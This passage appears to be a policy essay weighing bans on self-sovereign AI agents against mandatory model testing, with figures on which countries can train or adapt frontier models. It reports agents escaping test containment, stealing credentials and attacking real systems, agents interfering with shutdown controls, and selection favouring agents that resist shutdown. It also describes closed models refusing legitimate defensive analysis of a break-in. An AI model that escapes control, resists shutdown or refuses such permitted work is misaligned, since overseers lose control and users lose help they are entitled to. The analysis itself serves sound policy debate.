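The same reasoning would seem to justify banning start-ups, since any of them might commit fraud once it has money. Supporters of a ban on agents can answer that a company has directors whom a court can later question, fine or jail, so the law can wait until the company does something wrong. This answer depends on the accountability argument, so it has little force against an agent that runs on an ordinary cloud account, which a court can order the cloud company to close.

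### Selection among agents

Selection could produce a population of badly behaved agents even if no individual agent ever changed. Suppose there are 99 law-abiding agents and one that defrauds its customers, and all of them spend their profits on making copies. Fraud pays better, so the fraudulent line doubles every five weeks and the others every ten. After *n* weeks the numbers are

law-abiding agents = 99 × 2^(*n*/10)

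fraudulent agents = 2^(*n*/5)

The two groups are equal in size after about 66 weeks, and from then on most agents are fraudulent. This happens even if nobody intends it, as long as agents differ in behaviour, copies inherit that behaviour, and bad behaviour earns more money.

Selection can also favor agents that disobey. If a court orders a thousand agents to shut down and 990 comply, every later copy descends from the ten that didn't. On Spore.fun, each agent already starts by issuing a token and depends on demand for it to survive. That rewards an agent for attracting speculators, whether or not it does anything useful.

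The outcome depends on how quickly people remove fraudulent agents. If hosts, customers and police took down enough copies to stretch the fraudulent agents' doubling time to twenty weeks, those agents would make up a shrinking share of the population. So the selection argument assumes that enforcement against fraud is weak, and weak enforcement would also make a blanket ban less effective. Supporters of a ban reply that a host can check whether a customer has a responsible owner more easily than it can detect a well-hidden fraud. Nobody has measured any of these rates in a real population of self-supporting agents.

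### How close such agents are

In autumn 2026, Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, which has the same main title as Hu and Rong's paper. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026) summarises the CNAS report on a blog whose stated author is an AI agent.

According to Hermes, the report distinguishes persistent agents from sovereign ones. Both run outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that it can complete, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) describes the worry as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task.

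The pathway to sovereignty involves seven capabilities. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep its own model and computing running and revise its own goals. It has expanded sovereignty if it can also acquire resources, grow a population of copies, coordinate them, resist shutdown and improve itself. The report describes this stage as "proliferation with no kill switch".

A lawmaker would have to choose between this definition and Qu and colleagues' definition, because they cover different agents. The abandoned code-writing agent supports itself, so it could count as self-sovereign for Qu and colleagues, but CNAS would not call it sovereign if it never revises its goal of writing code for clients. An agent that ran on stolen computing and changed its own goals could meet the minimal CNAS definition even if it earned no money.

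The CNAS report concludes, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." According to Hermes, the report's evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems. Mawson (2026) adds in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, some of which involved agents interfering with shutdown controls.

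These incidents are good evidence that agents can get out of a test environment, but much weaker evidence that an agent could then keep itself running. OpenAI's agents stole passwords and access keys during the Hugging Face attack. A sovereign agent could use such credentials to take over new machines, but these agents never tried to move themselves to other machines.

The report on cyber-capable agents suggests 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when the systems it describes will become feasible, based on trends in which AI abilities double every seven or eight months. That rate now looks slow, because in November 2026 METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Keeping a server paid for is also easier than spending months inside a well-defended network, so an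 agent that can only keep itself running could arrive before one that can do both.

### Three things a law could forbid

A government could ban self-sovereign agents, ban people from deliberately releasing them, or deny the agents property and legal personhood, the status that lets a company own things, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. These three laws would treat the same events quite differently.

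| Event | Ban on ownerless agents | Ban on deliberate release | No property or personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist launches an agent that nobody can stop | Illegal from the start | The hobbyist commits a crime | Legal, but the agent owns nothing |
| An owner dies and the agent carries on | Illegal from then on | No crime | Legal, but it can't own its savings |
| An agent escapes from a laboratory by accident | Illegal once it has left the company's control | No crime, unless the law also covers negligence | The company can't pass the blame to the agent |
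| A criminal runs an agent and can stop it at any time | Not covered | Not covered | Little effect |

CNAS chose an approach close to the middle option. According to Hermes, it asks Congress to "hold those who release sovereign agents liable for the harms that follow". It also wants leading developers to test for sovereign capabilities, lawmakers to require transparency and incident reports, and companies to work with government agencies to build kill switches and isolated test sites. A public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group would coordinate the defence. Judging by the Conficker clean-up, such a body might contain an outbreak without ending it. Hermes's summary mentions no ban on the agents themselves. The same three researchers sent the US government *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* in March, so they are hardly opposed to agents in general.

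Civil liability deters people only up to what they can pay. A large company has a great deal to lose, but a student who releases an agent for fun can't compensate a bank for $50 million. A criminal penalty would give the student a stronger reason to reconsider. Qu and colleagues expect that some people will release agents for profit or as open-ended experiments, much as others launched Bitcoin, and a law on release would target them.

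The case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a computer worm in 1988, is a partial precedent. The worm infected roughly a tenth of the computers then on the internet. A jury convicted him under the federal computer crime law, and in 1991 an appeals court ruled that prosecutors didn't have to prove he had meant to cause damage. But his worm broke into other people's computers, so that kind of offence doesn't cover launching an agent that rents its servers and does honest work. A new offence could cover knowingly launching an agent without keeping any means of stopping it.

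Most current demands for tougher law target AI companies rather than people who release agents on purpose. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes that would hold the companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Mawson quotes the South African technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck, who thinks only consequences such as jail time will work. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says developers "can and should be held legally accountable" if they fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, altered or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

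Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in California's SB 53, in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. SB 53 and the EU code mainly require large developers to assess risks and report serious incidents. Neither makes it a crime for an individual to launch an ownerless agent.

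Efforts to deny AI legal personhood have advanced furthest in American state law. Republican majorities in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals and parts of the natural environment. A 2025 bill by Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican state representative in Ohio, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or managing companies and by holding the people behind them responsible for harm.

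Laws like these stop a company from blaming its own software, but they do little to an agent that is already running. Hu and Rong use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority, a right that others recognise, and control, the practical ability to make something happen. A statute can take away an agent's authority to own money, but whoever or whatever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet still controls what is in it. The agent could also pay a person to sign contracts for it.

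Denying agents legal personhood is also in tension with the accountability argument. A customer can sue a company because the law treats it as a person with its own money. A government that wanted agents to pay for the damage they cause might register them, require insurance and allow victims to sue them directly. Opponents of personhood reasonably worry that a developer could set up a risky agent as a separate legal person with very little money and leave victims to sue it instead of the developer.

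### Is an ownerless agent more dangerous?

The weakest step in the case for a blanket prohibition is the assumption that an agent without an owner is dangerous enough to outlaw even if it obeys the law. Agents with careless or criminal owners remain a separate problem.

The serious harm on record comes from agents that people or companies were running. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty targets and automated 80 to 90% of the operation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. These cases show that having an owner is a poor guarantee of good behaviour. They don't prove that ownerless agents are safer, since there have been hardly any to observe.

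Supporters could accept this and argue that an ownerless agent is worse because it takes longer to stop. Suppose any agent that breaks the law causes the same harm each week. Let *T*₁ be the number of weeks it takes to stop a criminal's agent, *T*₂ the number of weeks it takes to stop an ownerless one that has turned to crime, and *p* the chance that a lawful ownerless agent ever turns. The ownerless agent has the higher expected harm if

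*p* > *T*₁ / *T*₂

If police take four weeks to stop the criminal's agent and forty weeks to stop the ownerless one, the ownerless agent is the greater danger once its chance of turning harmful exceeds 10%. If the criminal lives in a country that won't cooperate and his agent also runs for forty weeks, the ownerless agent can never be the greater danger on this measure. A criminal owner may even make an agent harder to stop, because he can restart it, give it money and move it when a host closes his account.

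A careless owner is different because he usually wants to help once he learns what has happened. OpenAI could shut down its agents because they were on its own machines. Such an owner makes an agent safer, and a law requiring every agent to have an owner would prevent some harm.

The public is protected if someone within reach of the law can stop the agent, which doesn't always depend on whether it has an owner. A cloud company can switch off an ownerless agent that rents an ordinary server. But an owner who runs an agent on the kind of infrastructure Hu and Rong describe, and keeps no key, can't switch it off. A ban on launching agents that nobody can stop would cover the second case but not the first.

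## The case against bans, and for testing models instead

Opponents of bans disagree about how much any law can achieve. Dean Ball thinks no law can keep self-sovereign agents from appearing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks governments can slow dangerous AI but would gain little by barring American companies from open-weight models. Technology companies and think tanks add that such a ban would hurt lawful users. Several of these critics want governments to require safety tests instead and forbid only the models that fail.

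### Ball's inevitability argument

In his essay *On the Loose* (2026), published in Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that self-sovereign agents are coming whatever governments do. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful agents acquire the traits of self-sovereignty. Some of these traits make an agent worth paying for, and others come with greater intelligence and the ability to work on long tasks. Any capable agent with a long-term goal also has a reason to protect its money, computing and copies, because losing them would frustrate the goal. It doesn't have to be conscious.
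2. No rule binds every developer on Earth. Alignment, the work of making a model's goals match its developers' intentions, is an unsolved problem, and nobody can impose a solution on every AI company.
3. Someone will release such agents on purpose, even if none escapes from a laboratory. Ball has met people, some of them well funded, who told him they intend to do it, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation can never be unsafe.
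4. Therefore no ban can prevent self-sovereign agents from existing.

This argument is hard to refute because it requires only one developer outside the rules and one person willing to release an agent. People have already launched rough versions, such as Truth Terminal, for art or profit. The weakest premise is that useful agents become self-sovereign. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly capable but did not try to move to other machines. However, someone who deliberately releases an agent can tell it to keep itself running.

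Governments may still have good reason to restrict self-sovereign agents even if no ban can prevent them. Laws against counterfeiting have never eliminated forged banknotes, but they keep forgeries rare enough for shops to accept cash.

Some invented numbers show the gap. Suppose 1,000 people could release a self-sovereign agent, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

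1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

and the expected number of releases is ten. Now suppose a criminal penalty cuts each person's chance to 0.1%. At least one release is still 63% likely in the first year and almost certain within ten, so Ball is right that the agents arrive. But the expected number falls from ten a year to one.

The value of that reduction depends on whether the agents copy themselves. If they don't, there are about 90% fewer of them. If their numbers double every ten weeks, starting with a tenth as many delays their growth by only about 33 weeks.

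Ball accepts some restrictions. He thinks deliberate release may one day be a crime, and he would not let ownerless agents buy up houses or operate bulldozers by default. He notes that large models are expensive to run, so agents can't multiply without limit. He opposes a total ban partly because he expects it to push lawful agents toward crime. He would rather give every agent a traceable identity.

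He also finds it plausible that, if hostile agents are inevitable, people should want more open-weight models to defend themselves with. But more open models would also give self-sovereign agents more models to run on without a provider that could cut them off. His claim therefore holds only if open models help defenders more than they help attackers.

### Amodei on banning business use

Amodei's argument is about a proposal to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its American rivals. By the time Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, American officials were reportedly considering the ban.

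Amodei replied the same day in a post for Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said his company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He thinks the proposed ban would help with neither of his two main fears about AI.

He is more afraid that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. The worst model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

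He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he agrees that open weights may be riskier here. But a ban on business use would not apply to the people he is worried about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Making Airbnb replace Qwen in its customer-service agent would not affect a criminal with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

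This is a good argument against banning ordinary companies from using a model for ordinary work. It is weaker against restrictions on hosting, because some legitimate businesses run open models for anyone who pays, and an attacker can be one of their customers. It also mostly doesn't address the House committees' worries about dependence and insecure code, because in those cases the lawful business is the potential victim. It is also not a reason to let a developer publish a model known to be dangerous.

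Instead of a ban, Amodei wants tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing. He argues that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers partly evade chip controls and come within a few months of the American frontier.

The distillation proposal could become an indirect ban on Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* warns that American officials might approve open models from companies such as Mistral and Nvidia while using unproven accusations of distillation to keep out Chinese ones. Officials had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 was unlikely to have contributed significantly, given the timing. An American company that believes a rival has stolen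 its intellectual property can already take its evidence to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the country.

### What a ban would cost lawful users

Two groups of companies had written to Washington in the week before Amodei's post. On 22 July the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies asked the government not to deny startups access to models available abroad. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft and many others signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website. The signatories name three main benefits of open weights, and a ban would put all three at risk.

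One argument against bans is that open-weight models give more people access to advanced AI. A startup or university can build on an advanced model without training its own or paying frontier-model prices for every task. Researchers can also examine how the model behaves, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Brookings, a Washington think tank, adds in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) that open models help teach the next generation of AI researchers.

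Open models also face price competition because several companies can host the same one. This pushes the price toward the cost of the computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). A closed model's developer can charge more because it decides who may offer the model.

The third is control, because a company that runs its own copy can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and avoid depending on a single supplier. Brookings points out that a model can run on a device without contacting a data centre. This avoids a delay of a few tens of milliseconds, which is harmless in a chatbot but which Brookings considers unacceptable for navigating an electric vehicle or a search-and-rescue drone. A local model also keeps working when the connection fails.

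A ban on Chinese models would also raise difficult legal questions. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a modified version on a European server. The DHS order on DeepSeek already raises the same question about modified copies.

How much would be lost depends heavily on which models are banned. A ban on all open-weight models would take away every benefit the signatories describe, while a ban on Chinese models would leave American and European ones. However, the House committees found that the best American open model ranked only tenth, and the Manhattan Institute adds that American companies release open models irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next one.

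The evidence for the most dramatic predictions about a ban is thin. Harry Godfrey, who heads a lobby group for nearly 200 startups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). The startups' letter cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. That figure doesn't show how many depended on Chinese models or how hard those models would be to replace. DoorDash expected little trouble replacing most of its Chinese models.

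Brookings compares a ban to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It says the tariffs led to higher prices, less choice and less innovation at home, while Chinese cars gained market share elsewhere. The comparison supports the warning about economic costs, but it is less useful for judging danger, because a foreign hacker with a capable model might threaten Americans in a way that a foreign driver with a Chinese car doesn't.

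### Who profits from each position

Many of the letter's signatories make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing, and smaller firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI specialise in hosting. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that want cheap models to build on. DoorDash, a heavy user of Chinese models, also signed. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm with AI investments, according to his Atlantic Council biography.

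Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells access to closed models. It declined to sign, and David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. The measures he does support would also help Anthropic, because a crackdown on distillation would make its models harder to imitate and chip controls would hold back its Chinese rivals.

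OpenAI's and Google's motives for signing the letter are less clear. They are Anthropic's two largest rivals in closed models, and a ban might have brought them customers. Both stayed out at first and signed a little later. Their signatures are some evidence that the case for open weights appeals to companies whose business doesn't depend on them, though signing commits a company to little and Google also publishes open models.

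### Do open models help defenders?

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

The best example comes from Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. According to Brookings, its staff first turned to two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one. The staff then ran a compressed version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own infrastructure, which helped them work out how the break-in happened.

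Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and it signed the letter, so it had a reason to publicise this. Even so, the account is specific and describes a real drawback of safeguards. A developer can reduce this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for a vetting process, and it may not want to send logs containing passwords to an outside supplier.

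The signatories also compare open models with open-source software, where many programmers can inspect the code and repair its flaws. The comparison only partly holds. Nobody can read a model's trillions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, although researchers can probe them and test how the model behaves. Repairs also differ, because a patch for a web browser protects everyone who installs it. If researchers make a model refuse to help with cyberattacks, an attacker can keep using the old version, so the repair does not protect his victims.

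Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. Biology worries him most. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Building a defence would take years, even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

Giving both sides the same model doesn't remove this imbalance, because trials and manufacturing would still be slow even if vaccine design were faster. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely software work, so a better model can speed up much of each, though slow patching may still leave defenders behind. The open letter's argument is therefore much more convincing for hacking than for pandemics. The same is true of Ball's suggestion that people arm themselves with open models, since he expects self-sovereign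 agents to operate mainly in the digital world.

Amodei's biological scenario is still a forecast, since nobody has publicly demonstrated that an open model can take a novice all the way to a working weapon. But developers can't wait for that demonstration to decide whether to publish a model, and they must release or withhold all of it, including the hacking skills that defenders want and any biological knowledge they don't need. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising way to make open weights safer. If developers could leave out the dangerous biology without weakening the model's other abilities, they could give defenders much of what they want at less risk.

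### How mandatory testing would work

Amodei would settle these questions by testing each model. He described the system in most detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which compares AI to aircraft. An airline can't fly a new type of plane until the aviation authority has certified it, and he wants something similar for frontier models.

Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would go to a qualified tester outside the company. The tester would assess four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

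In July Amodei applied this to open weights. He wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, and he thinks the results should determine whether open models are more dangerous. The industry proposals he welcomed would exempt less capable models, such as those from most startups and universities.

The Just Security article adds a sanction that could affect foreign developers: exclusion from the American market. Chinese and American models would have to pass the same tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering that market, and officials could withdraw a model later if further testing found a flaw. China could hardly object in principle, because it already screens models before developers can offer them to the public there, although it screens for political and other content.

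Proposals differ on who should do the testing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested an industry body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, run a network of vetted auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026 drawn from that proposal, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

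A mandatory testing requirement can still have little force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by being slow.

The tests could also help increase the supply of open models. American AI companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it to companies that commit to regularly publishing capable open-weight models, each after it passes an independent risk evaluation.

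### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would give the government much less power than Amodei's comparison with aircraft had suggested.

Under the bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion or include the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

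The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

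The evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they evaluated, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome inspections. The FRONTIER Act does set requirements for evaluators, but Hashim still considers Anthropic's draft better on company security, escapes and automated AI research.

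| | Amodei's July position | Just Security | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All sufficiently capable models | All models on the US market, with a focus on capable ones | Frontier developers' models |
| Tester | Left open | Left open, ideally an international agency in time | Self-certified evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
| If a model fails | Not spelled out; in June he wanted a government power to block it | No access to the US market | Commerce may ask a court to block it |
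| Foreign models | Testing must be global to be effective | Same tests as American models | Only as far as a US court's order reaches |

Anthropic took the damage thresholds from Californian law. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, defends the court's role in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and that he wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, replies that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

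Mowshowitz's objection has particular force for open weights. If a court blocks a closed model a month after release, the developer can switch it off. For an open-weight model, the order has to come before publication:

time to test + time to get an order < time until publication

Suppose an American developer allowed two weeks for safety evaluation, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. If the evaluators needed ten days to find a serious danger and another three to report it, the government would have one day to win its case. Mowshowitz notes that workplace-safety law lets a court issue an emergency order without notice, and with a similar rule for AI, one day might be enough. But the government would also have to prove that the danger was imminent. The harm from a published model may come months later, after someone has removed its safeguards and planned an attack, so a judge could accept that the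 model was dangerous but find that the danger was not imminent.

The law could solve the timing problem by forbidding publication until the evaluators had finished and the government had had time to respond. This would slightly delay every capable open model, including harmless ones.

Anthropic said it would revise the draft's restrictions on state laws. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Democrats may pass a law after they take control of Congress in January, but the White House could be unfriendly to it (Stanton,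 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Does testing escape the objections to bans?

Mandatory testing is a conditional ban if regulators can stop developers from publishing models that fail. Supporters of such tests can't fully accept Schnapper-Casteras's advice that regulators focus on "conduct, not code", because a model can fail before anyone has used it to do anything wrong.

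Testing lets developers publish most harmless models, while a blanket ban blocks them all. Suppose developers want to publish 100 models, five of them dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 5% of the harmless ones. The test would block four dangerous models and about five harmless ones. A blanket ban that everyone obeyed would block all five dangerous models and all 95 harmless ones.

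Whether the test is better than a ban depends on what the missed model can do. If it makes routine hacking a little easier, most people would accept the risk to keep some 90 useful models. If it can help someone start a pandemic, even one miss may be unacceptable. Supporters of a blanket ban could reasonably argue that tests for biological weapons capability aren't yet reliable enough for an irreversible decision. They would still have to explain how a ban would stop the same model from being released in another country.

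Amodei's complaint that a ban on American businesses misses the bad actors also applies to testing. If Moonshot's next model failed an American test, Just Security's proposal would keep it off the American market, and Airbnb could not lawfully build on it. A criminal could still download it from a server abroad. The threat of exclusion might persuade a developer with many paying American customers to make its model safer, but it would have less influence on one that gives its weights away.

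Tests also can't recall a model that is already public, but unlike bans, they can help people prepare for its misuse. CAISI and AISI tested Chinese open-weight models after release and learned roughly what attackers could now do. They didn't need the developers' permission, because anyone can download the weights. A bank that reads the results can repair its systems sooner, even if its government can't block the model.

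A test before release would also come too late for some accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. For this reason, Amodei asks companies in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), to give outside evaluators employee-level access, so they can watch how a model is trained and used long before its release. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators this access.

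Self-sovereign agents are harder to address by testing models, because an agent's independence comes only partly from its model. A tester can measure whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown, but someone may later fine-tune away its refusals and add a cryptocurrency wallet, rented servers and an instruction to keep itself running. If testers failed every model that could run such an agent, they might have to fail most frontier models, since the same skills make an agent useful to a business.

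Ball's point that no rule binds every developer therefore counts against testing as well as bans. Amodei concedes in his July post that effective testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

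## How many countries can build the capability, and how soon

Much of the case against bans depends on the claim that many countries can develop whatever one country forbids. "Develop" can mean several things, and their costs differ greatly. Training a frontier model from scratch is the hardest. Matching a frontier model that is a few years old is easier, and altering a published model is cheap. Running agents on a published model takes only a suitable machine or an account with a hosting company.

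### Who can do what

| Ability | Who had shown it by late 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model near the frontier | Six developers in July | United States, China |
| Matching GPT-4, the best model of early 2023 | At least nine developers | United States, China; France came very close |
| Altering a published model | The makers of over 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, among others | No count exists; probably most |
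| Running agents on a published model | Anyone with a large enough server or a hosting account | No count exists; probably nearly all |

In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that six developers had a model scoring above 50 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines its test results. Four are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta) and two are Chinese (Moonshot AI and Zhipu). For most of the period since late 2022, only one or two companies at a time had held the lead.

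The number of countries at the frontier depends on the cut-off. In the version of its index that Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google came next with 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. A cut-off of 50 points would include only the United States, and lowering it to 46 would add China.

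China has many more developers than these lists suggest. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. CAISI had already noticed in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were joining the leading developers of open-weight models. A sanction on one of them would achieve little if several others could take its place. But the Chinese government could stop all of them with a single rule, so the number of countries matters more for a ban than the number of companies.

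More developers can match an older model. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Capabilities Index. Two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 scored 126 and 122 on it, and five American and four Chinese developers have models that score higher than both. The French company Mistral reached 121 in April 2024. Falcon-40B, which an institute in the United Arab Emirates released in 2023, scored 104. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Artificial Analysis, says that France, South Korea and the UAE have made notable contributions and that Australia has no frontier developer.

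GPT-4 is now a low standard. It could not build working attacks on its own, which is the ability that worries governments about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a model from outside the United States approaching that level. A country that can train its own GPT-4 may still be years from a model like Mythos Preview.

Altering a published model is much more common than building one. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives the figure for Qwen's variants and argues that most governments will never have the resources to build frontier models and will instead adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, found that many governments were announcing national AI projects without clear funding or technical staff. It also reports that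 experts widely regard complete self-sufficiency as unfeasible.

Running the largest models is harder than downloading them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A top gaming graphics card holds about 2% of that, so an agent's owner would need several data-centre servers or would have to pay a company that has them. But the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks with time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

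A published model can also do serious work without the support of a national AI programme. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

So many countries can alter models and run agents, but few can train frontier models. Countries that only alter models need somebody else to publish them first. The four developers at the top of Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* are Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all Chinese. If they stopped publishing, other countries could keep the copies they had but would wait much longer for better ones. Chinese developers may already be starting to withhold models. Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, and Artificial Analysis'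 *MiniMax-M4* lists the December model from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, as proprietary.

### How far behind the followers are

The gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States because the best open models are Chinese. The two gaps differ, though people often treat them as the same, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. The measurements also use different units. CAISI and Epoch AI estimate a lag in months, Artificial Analysis compares points, and Bloomberg Intelligence gives a percentage, reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

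| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open model and best model overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Best open model and best model overall | October 2026 | 12 points |
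| ChinaTechNews | Chinese and American models | June 2026 | 6% |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average lag across the days between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day being measured. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated every score many times from random resamples of the results. It treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons between these estimates.

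This rule is generous to open models. When the researchers required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), so under the stricter rule it was at least five months behind.

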